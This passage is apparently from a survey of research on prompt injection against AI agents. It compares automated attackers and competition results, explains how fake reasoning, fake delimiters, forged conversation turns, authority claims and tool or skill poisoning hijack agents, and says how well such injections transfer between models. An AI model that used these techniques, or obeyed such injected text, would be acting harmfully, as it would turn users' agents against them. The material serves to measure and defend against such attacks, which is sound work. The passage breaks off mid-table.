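Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of attempts, and emotional manipulation the lowest, at 1.6%. The order in between means little, because 24 of the 27 strategies fall between 3.0% and 4.3%, and an attempt with four labels counts towards all four. Some labels are so broad that they would look universal in almost any collection. For example, about half of all attempts (138,511) argue that the harmful action is justified.

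The organisers also listed the top three strategies for tool-use, coding and computer-use agents. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful shell command in a chain of harmless ones, appears on more than one list. Dziemian and colleagues expected such differences because attackers want different things from different kinds of agent. But three random lists of three strategies out of 27 would also have about one overlap, so the differences could mean either that the best strategy depends on the agent's task or that the rankings are mostly noise.

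The lists for different model families agree more. Fake reasoning is in the top three for OpenAI's models, Claude models and open-weight models, and the chance that three random lists would all include the same strategy is under 4%. The OpenAI and Claude lists also share fake delimiters, which are markup that makes planted text look like a new part of the conversation. Some of this agreement may arise because competitors could paste the same text into another model, but usually had to rewrite it for another scenario.

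When the organisers replayed successful attacks, fake reasoning was no longer the most successful technique. It succeeded 27% of the time, compared with about 30% for fake delimiters, forged conversation turns and ready-made tool calls. As in the overall results, these replay rates are far above the contest rates. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models use different formats for their reasoning, so a passage that imitates one model's format may work less well on another. Contest participants could adjust the format until it worked, whereas a replayed text is fixed. This explanation is plausible, but the gap is only three points. If fake reasoning is as common in the replay set as among all successes, only about 185 of the 2,679 attacks use it, and chance alone could produce such a gap.

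Independent rediscovery is stronger evidence that a technique is general. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's trained attacker also came up with fake reasoning, which reliably worked against a wide range of models. The paper calls the discovery independently novel, although people had used the same idea in the 2025 challenge.

### Trying every technique on one model

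Competition participants have little reason to try techniques they expect to fail, so their successes can't show how many techniques a model is vulnerable to. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, present an automated attacker, AutoPI, that tries them all. It uses the taxonomy from their survey, which has six classes of technique, each of which changes one aspect of the injected text:

- the instruction itself
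- its apparent source
- how legible it is
- the reason it gives to comply
- the situation it describes
- the form of response it demands

The classes contain 34 techniques, such as claiming authority or switching to another language, and 132 more specific sub-techniques. In each test case, AutoPI first tries a fixed template from the benchmark. A language model then writes one short injection for every sub-technique and revises each failure up to three times using feedback from a judge. AutoPI stops at the first success in each case. A technique counts as covered if at least one successful injection in the whole benchmark uses it.

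Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI in AgentDojo against Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B. They compared it with the trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, with PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance, and with AutoDojo, which uses a language model to optimise injections.

| Attacker | Cases broken on Qwen3.6-35B | Techniques covered on Qwen3.6-35B | Cases broken on Haiku 5.5 | Techniques covered on Haiku 5.5 |
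|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | 43% | 31 of 34 | 6 of 97 | 9 of 34 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 87% | 21 | 5 of 97 | 7 |
| PIMiner | 65% | 22 | 5 of 97 | 4 |
| AutoDojo | 62% (easier cases only) | 21 | 4 of 57 | 1 |
| AgentDojo's fixed template | 10% | 5 | 4 of 97 | 5 |

The attackers had different numbers of attempts, so the table doesn't rank them at equal cost.

Almost every technique in the taxonomy works on Qwen3.6-35B in at least one case. AutoPI covered all six classes on that model but missed three techniques. It stops at the first success, so those three may have come too late in its search.

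The Haiku 5.5 results rest on far fewer successes. The fixed template alone broke four cases, and it counts as five techniques in three classes. AutoPI broke only two cases that the template didn't, so two injections presumably account for the other four techniques and two classes. There are too few successes to tell whether Haiku 5.5 resists the remaining 25 techniques or AutoPI just didn't write good enough versions of them.

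Using one taxonomy both to write attacks and to count them risks some circularity. Damianakis and Psounis reduced this risk by having another language model label every attacker's successes without seeing which attacker wrote them or what technique was intended. In random samples of 98 successes per attacker, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4, and *Climbing the Hill* 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner is therefore small at around a hundred successes, and it grows with more successes because AutoPI keeps finding rare techniques while PIMiner mostly reuses the same ones.

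### Automated attackers settle on a few techniques

More than 99% of the successful injections from *Climbing the Hill* include a claim of authority, and 95% include an argument that the agent has an obligation to act. PIMiner's three most common techniques appear in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successful injections. Five techniques each appear in at least 76% of AutoDojo's.

These percentages are hard to interpret partly because longer injections have room for more techniques. The median successful injection has 219 words in *Climbing the Hill* and 31 in AutoPI's sweep. A claim of authority may also appear in nearly every injection without being the reason those injections work.

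The clearest evidence comes from two runs of AutoPI. One swept the taxonomy, as above. The other only rewrote AgentDojo's fixed template, repeatedly, until something worked. With the same language model and 529 attempts per case in both runs, rewriting broke 67% of cases and the sweep broke 43%. But the rewrites covered only 20 techniques, all of which had appeared by the hundredth attempt, and 99% of the successful rewrites kept a technique from the original template. An attacker whose only goal is to break as many cases as possible therefore has good reason to stay close to its first success.

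Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often converged on a narrow class of strategies, and that training against a varied group of defenders prevented this. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) gives earlier examples, in which a model trained against a fixed opponent used a very narrow range of strategies.

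An attacker may not settle on the technique that works best against the target. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in just 36% when the attacker was limited to forging conversation turns. The general attacker could also forge turns, but evidently didn't do it enough.

### When repetition looks like universality

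If an attacker uses the same trick in every case, its successful attacks will look alike across many cases. A search for universal clusters would then find a large one, even if many other tricks would have worked equally well.

Damianakis and Psounis measured how repetitive each attacker is by masking the attacker's goal in every text and calculating an effective number of distinct injections. This number is 1 if all the texts are identical, and equals the number of texts if they have nothing in common. For 98 successes on Qwen3.6-35B, it was 9.7 for both AutoPI and PIMiner, 5.9 for *Climbing the Hill* and 3.4 for AutoDojo. The values depend on the encoder. With a second encoder, PIMiner scored higher than AutoPI, but AutoDojo was still the most repetitive of these attackers.

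AgentDojo's fixed template shows how misleading this can be. It broke 98 cases on Qwen3.6-35B, and since those 98 texts differ only in the attacker's goal, a cluster search might well report a larger universal attack than any from the Arena. Yet the template succeeds in only about 10% of AgentDojo's cases. When Damianakis and Psounis tried it on the same model in the 41 scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, it broke none of them. At a 10% success rate, the chance of no successes would be about 1%. AgentDojo's designers wrote the template for their own scenarios, and the Arena usually also requires the attack to stay hidden from the user.

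A more versatile attacker can instead make a collection look less universal. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then tested the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which they attribute to the attacker having learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. If the attacker had stopped after finding one trick that worked on all nine models, the models might have looked much more alike.

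Counting similar successes therefore can't separate the attacker's habits from the targets' weaknesses. Running a fixed template in every scenario on every model, and counting the failures too, comes closer to separating them. The 2025 challenge organisers published such rates for one template on five models, but the 2026 paper gives none for its five clusters.

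## Do injections written by search algorithms carry over to new tasks and new models?

An injection that a search algorithm finds on one model often keeps working when the user's task changes, but much less often when the model changes. In the most detailed test on agents, gradient search on a small Qwen model produced attacks that succeeded 22 to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That test covered only the near-gibberish injections that gradient search produces. Injections in ordinary language may transfer better, but there is less evidence on them, and it is more mixed.

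### Suffixes for chatbots, 2023 and 2024

The idea that optimised text can move between models comes from jailbreaking. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG searches for a suffix, a 20-token string that a user adds to a prohibited request. The search minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing. To make one suffix work on many requests, they summed the gradients over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also summed the gradients over several open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families.

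On a single model, the suffixes carried over well to new requests. One suffix for Vicuna-7B worked on 98 of 100 requests not used in the search. Zou and colleagues then tried suffixes on the closed chatbots of the time, with 388 new requests.

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Better of two from Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0% |
| One from Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
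| Any of four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

The last row counts a request as broken if any of four suffixes works, one of which joins the other three together, so it overstates what an attacker gets from a single suffix. Zou and colleagues also noticed that success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, which suggests that the suffix was overfitting to the source models.

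A year later, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They ran the search three times for each group of source models, used a safety classifier to judge the answers, and counted only the increase over the same request without a suffix. Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from the earlier paper's source models had some effect on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but on average none on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B or one version of Starling-7B. Those last three had undergone preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

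Some of the negative results are weak evidence against transfer, because the suffixes barely worked even on the models they were optimized on. Suffixes found by a search on Llama-2-13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Two of the three suffixes found by a joint search on the 7B and 13B versions got no harmful answers from either. The suffixes found on Vicuna are better evidence against universality, because Vicuna is easy to break with such suffixes, yet they had no effect on Llama-2-7B.

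Suffixes again transferred much better to new requests than to new models. Meade and colleagues found that, on four models without preference training, suffixes did better on 25 unseen requests from the same benchmark than on the 25 used in the search.

These chatbots are long obsolete, but a recent experiment on small models had a similar result. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a suffix for Gemma-2-2B that worked on 10 of its 22 training requests and 7 of 22 new ones. The same suffix worked on 2 of the 22 training requests with the older Gemma-1.1-2B and on none with the larger Gemma-2-9B, so even models from one family don't necessarily share a weakness.

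### GCG and TAP against agents

An injection has to produce a particular tool call, so methods built for jailbreaks need some changes. Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG and TAP to AgentDojo.

For GCG, they had the search make a plain sentence more likely, one in which the agent agrees to carry out the attacker's goal. In Nadia's case, the sentence would be a promise to add the ferns to her calendar. They didn't target the tool call itself because tool calls are long strings with a lot of punctuation. In a small comparison, targeting the sentence instead raised the success rate from about 5% to about 13%. The search adjusts 15 tokens before the attacker's request and 15 after it, over 800 steps, and tries 256 candidate substitutions at each step. The request itself stays in plain English.

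In TAP, the attacker model, GPT-5, starts three branches, each with its own injection. At each level of the tree, it writes three variations of every surviving injection, and the agent runs with each one. GPT-5-mini scores the agent's first response from 1 to 10, and the eight highest-scoring injections survive, down to a depth of five. GPT-5 uses the score, the agent's reply and any tool calls to write the next variations.

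Both methods have a single-task and a task-universal form. The task-universal form looks for a wrapper, text to place before and after a slot for the attacker's goal. If *x* is the wrapper, *c*ᵢ is everything else in the agent's input in case *i*, and *y*ᵢ is the output that the attacker wants there, the search should find the *x* that maximises

P(y₁ | c₁, x) + P(y₂ | c₂, x) + … + P(yₖ | cₖ, x)

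In one case, Nadia might ask which messages need a reply, and in another, a colleague might ask for a list of invoices. Since the same *x* appears in every term, a trick that depends on one request helps only one term.

In practice, GCG minimises the average loss, which favours generality more strongly than this sum does. Suppose one wrapper has success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 in three cases, and another has 0.5 in all three. The first has the higher sum, 1.81 against 1.5, but GCG would choose the second because its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) is lower, 0.69 against 1.61. TAP averages the evaluator's scores, so the worst case affects its choice less than it affects GCG's.

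The test set pairs five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four suites (office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging), for a total of 80 pairs. The universal searches trained on 18 pairs, which combined three user tasks with two goals in each suite except travel. Hofer and colleagues held out travel to see whether attacks would work in an unfamiliar setting. They ran every search four times and tested each resulting injection six times.

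In this design, each success rate comes from 1,920 agent runs, but the runs behind the universal rate are far from independent. They use just four wrappers, so one lucky or unlucky search can change that rate a lot, whereas the single-task rate averages over 320 searches.

### New tasks on the same model

On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP succeeded in 45.2% of runs and single-task TAP in 44.6%, so an attacker who didn't know the user's request did about as well as one who did. The universal wrappers were almost as successful on the held-out Travel suite. TAP's success rate there averaged about 21% across Qwen3-4B and GPT-5, and since it was zero on GPT-5, it must have been about 42% on Qwen3-4B.

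Universal GCG reached 24.1% on Qwen3-4B, and its success rate fell more steeply as the tasks became less similar to the training set. The gradients may have contributed very little. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random tokens and kept the rest of the search the same, the success rate on two suites was about 33%, compared with 25% for standard GCG.

Without any search, the plain request succeeded about 25% of the time on Slack and 20% on Banking, but almost never on Workspace or Travel. Its average success rate across the four suites was about 11%, nearly half that of GCG. GCG injections contain the same plain request, so some of their success on new tasks is not due to the optimised tokens.

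GPT-5 was much harder to break. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly against it, so these attacks were not transferred from another model. Universal TAP succeeded in 4.7% of runs and single-task TAP in 4.5%, but the four universal wrappers broke about 30% of the pairs at least once, compared with about 14% for the single-task injections.

However, the universal wrappers for GPT-5 never worked on Travel. On the other three suites, their success rate must have been about 6.3%, and they worked at least once on about 40% of the pairs. At that rate, Travel's 480 runs should have produced around 30 successes, so the zero isn't just run-to-run noise. Hofer and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to the training domains, since the wrappers did at least as well on new combinations of tasks within those domains as on familiar ones.

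The wording of the injections makes this plausible. On Qwen3-4B, a generic claim of authority often worked on the first attempt, whatever the user had asked for. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims. The injections that worked on it looked like part of the document, or presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task. Wording that suits a bank statement may look out of place in a hotel listing.

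Travel may also be a hard suite to attack. The plain request almost never worked there, even on Qwen3-4B, and there were only four wrappers to try. Single-task TAP would be a useful comparison because it searches on the Travel pairs themselves. If it also failed on GPT-5, the zero would more likely reflect Travel's difficulty than a failure to transfer.

### Why universal attacks need a strong attacker model

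Everything above used GPT-5 to write TAP's injections. Hofer and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker model.

| Attacker model | Single-task, on Qwen3-4B | Universal, on Qwen3-4B | Single-task, on GPT-5 | Universal, on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

How much an attacker loses by not knowing the user's task depends on which model writes the attack. GPT-5-mini, the weaker attacker, was nearly as good as GPT-5 at single-task attacks on Qwen3-4B, but only about a quarter as good at universal ones. Its success rate fell by more than two thirds from single-task to universal attacks, while GPT-5's did not fall.

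The universal problem is harder in two ways. The wording has to fit every task, so the attacker can't mention the particular file or message that the agent is handling, as a single-task attacker can. The feedback is also less useful. A single-task attacker reads what the agent said and did after each attempt, but a universal attacker gets averages over the training tasks, which can show that a wrapper worked on a third of them but not why it failed on the rest. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the weaker model settles on narrow solutions.

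The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because it comes from comparing only four wrappers with another four. GPT-5-mini also sometimes refused to write attacks, and in a few cases it submitted an injection that warned the target about the injection. After Hofer and colleagues changed the instructions to discourage this, about 23% of its searches still ended in a refusal or an empty text. Because there were only four universal searches, one such failure would remove a quarter of the result, while it would hardly matter among the 320 single-task searches. Some of the fourfold difference could therefore reflect GPT-5-mini's safety training instead of its skill.

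An attacker with a capable model can also find universal attacks quickly. A universal TAP search took about 2.4 hours. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours, so covering all 80 pairs one at a time would take about 48 hours.

### New models

Hofer and colleagues replayed the GCG injections on seven models, including Qwen3-32B, using the same 20 task pairs for each. They chose these pairs because the attacks had worked on them against Qwen3-4B.

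| Target | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG | Retained share, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% | |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each | Under 5% each |

Hofer and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on the model family. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the universal injections still worked almost 30% of the time on Qwen3-235B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source model.

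That conclusion goes a little beyond the data, because all four models from other families are closed products from large developers, and none is a small open model like the source. The test therefore can't show whether Qwen text works only on Qwen models or only on models that are easy to hijack. Replaying the injections on Gemma3-4B, which Hofer and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper, would have helped. The one partial exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, since its sibling Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the easiest models to break in the second public competition.

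The 7.7% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash is uncertain because it comes from no more than four universal texts, with at most 37 successes in 480 runs. One text that works 31% of the time and three that never work would give the same rate.

The rates also aren't compared with how often the plain request in each injection succeeds without the optimised tokens, so some of the transfer to larger Qwen models may come from the request itself. Meade and colleagues avoided this problem in their chatbot tests by subtracting the success rate of the same requests without a suffix.

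The low transfer rate on GPT-5 is partly due to the model's robustness. TAP's success rate was below 5% even when it could search directly against GPT-5, so borrowed injections had little room to do well. One could instead normalise the transfer rate by the best rate that a direct attack achieves on the same target. By that measure, the borrowed injections would look somewhat better on GPT-5, but still far behind direct attacks.

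Most importantly, the replay contained no TAP text. The abstract says without qualification that attacks optimised on smaller open models do not transfer to frontier models like GPT-5, but the experiment shows this only for GCG. GPT-5 mostly ignored claims of authority, which suggests that many TAP injections from Qwen3-4B would fail on it too, but the study did not test them. The search also used only one source model, and Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that attacks from a joint search over several might transfer better, as in the original work on suffixes.

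### Mutating handwritten templates

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary-language injections on other models. Its tool, AgentVigil, borrows from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. The tool starts with a collection of handwritten templates. A tree search picks a promising one, and a small language model shortens, expands or rephrases it, writes something similar, or combines it with another template. The tool scores each new version based on how many tasks it hijacks, with a bonus for tasks that no earlier version had hijacked. It needs no information about the agent except whether the attack worked.

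Wang and colleagues ran the search against o3-mini on AgentDojo and against GPT-4o on VWA-adv, a benchmark of web agents. They then tried the five best templates from each search on unseen tasks, counting a task as broken if any of the five worked.

| Benchmark and target | Handwritten baseline | AgentVigil | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: o3-mini (source) | 34% | 65% | +31 |
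| AgentDojo: GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% | +15 |
| AgentDojo: GPT-4o | 25% | 19% | −6 |
| AgentDojo: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | −4 |
| VWA-adv: GPT-4o (source) | 44% | 59% | +15 |
| VWA-adv: GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% | +25 |
| VWA-adv: Gemini 2 Flash | 50% | 67% | +17 |
| VWA-adv: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% | −9 |

New tasks made little difference. On o3-mini, the success rate was 71% on the tasks used in the search and 65% on unseen ones. On GPT-4o, it was 60% and 59%. This is an easier test than the Travel suite, however, because Wang and colleagues divided the pairs of user task and attacker goal at random within each suite. An "unseen" pair can therefore combine a user task and a goal that both appeared in the search, but in different pairs. Their starting templates also allow a slot for the user's task. If the final versions kept that slot, the attacker had to know what the user would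 ask.

AgentVigil's results on new models don't really support its abstract's claim of "strong transferability". In three of the six transfers, the optimised templates did worse than the handwritten ones that came with the benchmark. AgentVigil had five attempts at each task, so the comparison may favour it if the handwritten baseline had fewer. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the optimised templates broke about 7 of the 173 test tasks, and the handwritten ones broke about 14. Those counts are small, but with that many test tasks, a search that helped in general should not do worse at all.

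The drop from o3-mini to GPT-4o is the most surprising. The same company made both models, and the handwritten baseline is not much worse on GPT-4o than on o3-mini. Yet the search added 31 points on o3-mini and lost 6 on GPT-4o. It seems to have overfitted to o3-mini, much as the early suffixes overfitted to their source models when the search ran too long.

Human-written text accounts for part of the success in the transfers that worked. AgentVigil's starting templates broke 63% of the AgentDojo tasks in the search set before any mutation, and the search raised this to 71%. *TROPT* (2026), a framework for comparing text optimisers, reports a similar result for jailbreaks. A handwritten template had a universality score of 72% with meaningless filler in place of an optimised suffix, while the filler alone scored 2%. Optimising the suffix added at most about 6 points to the template's score.

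### Attacks that people developed for one model

A target can be very vulnerable even when the transfer rate is low. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks themselves rather than with a search algorithm. They used a random subset of user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite to develop the attacks and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

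The team then reused the Workspace attacks in the other three suites, and they worked there too. So the attacks transferred to new user tasks and settings on the same model, as universal TAP did on Qwen3-4B. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the most resistant models of its time, and TAP never succeeded in the Travel runs against GPT-5, its counterpart in the TAP experiments. The red teamers may have been better than an automated search at finding general tricks, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been less robust than its baseline results suggested. CAISI tested only one model, so there is no way to tell which.

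A failed transfer doesn't show that a model is safe. AgentVigil's borrowed templates succeeded on only 4% of tasks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which on its own might have made the model look safe, but the red teamers reached 81%. The two tests used different tasks and possibly different versions of the model, but their baselines were close (8% and 11%), so the conditions can't have been wildly different. The main difference is that the red teamers could practise on the target.

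Success still depended heavily on the attacker's goal. CAISI looked separately at five goals, from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for some goals were far higher and others far lower. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average to 80%. An attack that "transfers to new tasks" may therefore work with new user requests but fail when the attacker's goal is more demanding.

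### Do the studies conflict?

The abstracts seem to disagree. Hofer and colleagues report that injections failed to transfer, while Wang and colleagues report that they transferred well. Much of the disagreement is explained by differences between the target models. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections from a small open model and replayed them on some of the most robust models available. Wang and colleagues mostly tested transfer of AgentVigil's injections between models of roughly similar strength, and these injections also failed against a much more robust model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo.

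Results in the opposite direction are consistent with this. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, attacks from GPT-5 transferred far better than those from DeepSeek-R1, and the tasks hijacked on the strongest model were roughly a subset of those hijacked on weaker ones. Those injections didn't come from a search against any one model, but the results suggest that which models an attack moves between, and in which direction, can matter as much as how the attack was made.

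Robustness can't fully explain the results, because AgentVigil's templates also became much less effective between o3-mini and GPT-4o. Transfer also seems to depend on how narrowly a search fits its source, which is only partly determined by the number of training tasks. Why injections developed on one model family so often fail on others is a separate question. Reinforcement learning may help avoid that failure, because trained attackers write new text for each case. Yin and colleagues report that theirs also worked on a benchmark that wasn't used in training.

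Two recent studies are harder to reconcile with the GCG result. *SEAL* (2026) poisons the tools an agent uses. Triggers that its search optimised on open Qwen and Llama models remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, the same kind of weak-to-strong transfer that failed in AgentDojo. One of its two kinds of trigger transferred less well, and triggers from Qwen worked better on Llama models than triggers from Llama did on Qwen models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) plants instructions in skills, which are files that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of job. After refinement on one source model, its attacks succeeded on other models 78.57% to 96.88% of the time, although each test used only samples that had passed a screening on the source model.

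The injection point probably explains some of the difference. Nadia's assistant has no reason to obey a newsletter, and developers train models to ignore instructions in such places. But an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in its skills and tool descriptions, so a strong model may resist attacks there little better than a weak one. If so, the weak-to-strong barrier may still hold for emails and web pages, but these studies show that it isn't a general property of optimised text.

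A small experiment of fewer than 5,000 agent runs would fill the remaining gap in the evidence. Hofer and colleagues' searches produced four universal TAP wrappers for Qwen3-4B and four for GPT-5. The experiment would run each set on the other model, with the plain request as a control. It would show whether ordinary-language injections developed on a weak model fail on GPT-5 as badly as the gibberish did, and whether the injections that work on GPT-5 also work on Qwen3-4B, which is vulnerable to much cruder ones.

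## Does a trained attacker model transfer better than the injections it writes?

A trained attacker model has an advantage over its stored injections when the task changes, because it can write a new injection that fits. Most of that advantage disappears when only the target model changes, because an attacker that gets no feedback from the new target writes the same kind of text as before. That text can still work well. In a September 2026 test, an attacker trained against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded in 22 to 95% of cases within ten attempts on six models that were not used in its training. But an attacker trained only on a weak model transferred about as badly as the gibberish from gradient search, so the choice of training targets seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning.

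### Reusing the text or the writer

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues give their attacker three pieces of information for each test case: the user's request, the attacker's goal, and the place where the injection will appear. For Nadia's newsletter, these would be her question about which messages need a reply, the ferns entry, and the body of the email. If Nadia asks for a list of invoices instead, a stored paragraph that refers to her original question no longer fits, but the attacker can write a new one that mentions invoices. A real garden centre wouldn't be given her request, so it would have to guess it before writing the injection.

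A change of model is different because it doesn't change the attacker's input. Yin and colleagues give the attacker the same instructions for every target, without naming the model the agent runs on, and after training it doesn't receive the target's responses. For any given case, its injections for the old and new models therefore come from the same distribution. Running the attacker again for the new model is equivalent to replaying a random sample of everything it wrote for the old one, including the failures.

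Replaying only the successes would probably work more often per attempt, because it leaves out many weak injections, but it would cover fewer tasks. With ten attempts at each of 180 coding tasks, the attacker succeeded on 105 against GPT-5.6-Terra and 144 against the newer GPT-6-Luna. At least 39 of those 144 tasks had no successful injection against GPT-5.6-Terra to replay. Yin and colleagues didn't test this kind of replay, so nobody knows which method would work better overall.

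### Why an attacker that never succeeds learns nothing

In each round of training, the attacker writes a batch of injections for one case and earns a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the rest of its batch:

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the batch) / standard deviation of rewards in the batch

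The update makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. If one injection in ten succeeds, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the success gets an advantage of 3 and each failure gets −0.33. If all ten fail or all ten succeed, every advantage is zero and there is nothing to reinforce.

A batch is therefore only useful if it contains both outcomes. When each of *K* injections has a chance *s* of success, the probability of such a batch is

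1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

If a batch has ten injections and each has a 1% chance of success, about one batch in ten is useful. At 0.01%, about one batch in a thousand is useful, and the attacker may use up its budget before it learns anything.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *PISmith* that an attacker model trained with plain GRPO tends to repeat its first few successes, writing nearly the same text every time, before it has found anything that works widely. Their method, also called PISmith, adds a bonus for varied output while successes are rare and gives those successes extra weight. They tested it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small model trained to resist injections, using 13 benchmarks of question answering and similar tasks without tools. Plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of attempts and PISmith in 87%. The success rate was 57% with the bonus alone and 9% with the extra weight alone.

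*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) trains its attacker, RL-Hammer, on a weak model and a robust one at the same time. An injection that succeeds against only one of them still receives part of the reward, so the attacker can start learning from the weak model and then reuse what also works on the robust one.

AutoInject, a method from Chen and colleagues, makes up for the missing signal by using a second language model to compare each new suffix with the best one so far. The model estimates which is more likely to work, even if both have failed. On the Banking tasks in AgentDojo, this comparison raised the success rate against GPT-5-nano from 25.0% to 36.6%.

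Yin and colleagues trained PISmith and RL-Hammer directly against the newest targets, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and neither method had a single success in the final tests. Giving extra weight to rare successes can't help if there are none. AutoInject's comparisons might help in that case, but its published tests are on older models.

### A sequence of harder targets

*Climbing the Hill* avoids the problem by training one attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. The attacker starts as Qwen3-4B, and each stage continues from the previous stage's weights. Every stage uses the same training algorithm (PISmith) and the same tasks, the 180 GitHub cases in AgentDyn. The final tests use all 560 AgentDyn cases, which also cover shopping and daily life.

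| Training sequence | Tested on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna only | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra only | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

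The attacker wrote ten injections for each case, and ASR@1 is the share of all of them that succeeded.

Each training stage depends on the attacker from the previous stage transferring at least slightly to the new target. Before training on Terra, Yin and colleagues tested two frozen candidate attackers on it, 1,800 times each. The one trained only on GPT-5-nano never succeeded, while the one also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, or about 34 times across 11 of the 180 cases. That rate is too low to be much use in an attack, but it was enough for training to raise ASR@10 to 45.0%.

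This test takes little compute compared with a full stage of training. Ordering the targets from weak to strong isn't enough, because the attacker has to succeed at least occasionally on the next target, and an attacker that has beaten a very weak model may not.

The difference between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano as a first target seems to come from what the attacker learns to write. In one example, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini loudly cancels the user's task and orders the agent to do something else, a kind of contradiction that robust models have learned to reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano keeps the user's task and presents the attacker's goal as a required first step. After training on Luna and Terra, it drops most of the pressure and describes a slightly longer task. Hofer and colleagues found that tree search produced a similar approach when attacking GPT-5 directly.

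One worked example can't show how common each style is, and *Climbing the Hill* reports only one result for each training sequence. Wen and colleagues found that the same recipe produced quite different strategies with different random seeds, so a second run on GPT-4o-mini might have found the gentler approach. Still, the gap between 1.4% and 87.5% is large enough that the first target probably makes a difference.

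### Six models absent from the training

Yin and colleagues then froze the attacker whose training had ended on Terra and ran it on six other models. One of these, Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD, was specially trained to resist adaptive injections. The table also includes Terra and GPT-5.6-Sol, a more robust model that the paper tests separately. The last column leaves out the GitHub cases, which the attacker had trained on, and is calculated from the published rates for the other two domains.

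| Target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@10 without GitHub cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (source) | 18.3% | 45.0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 91% |
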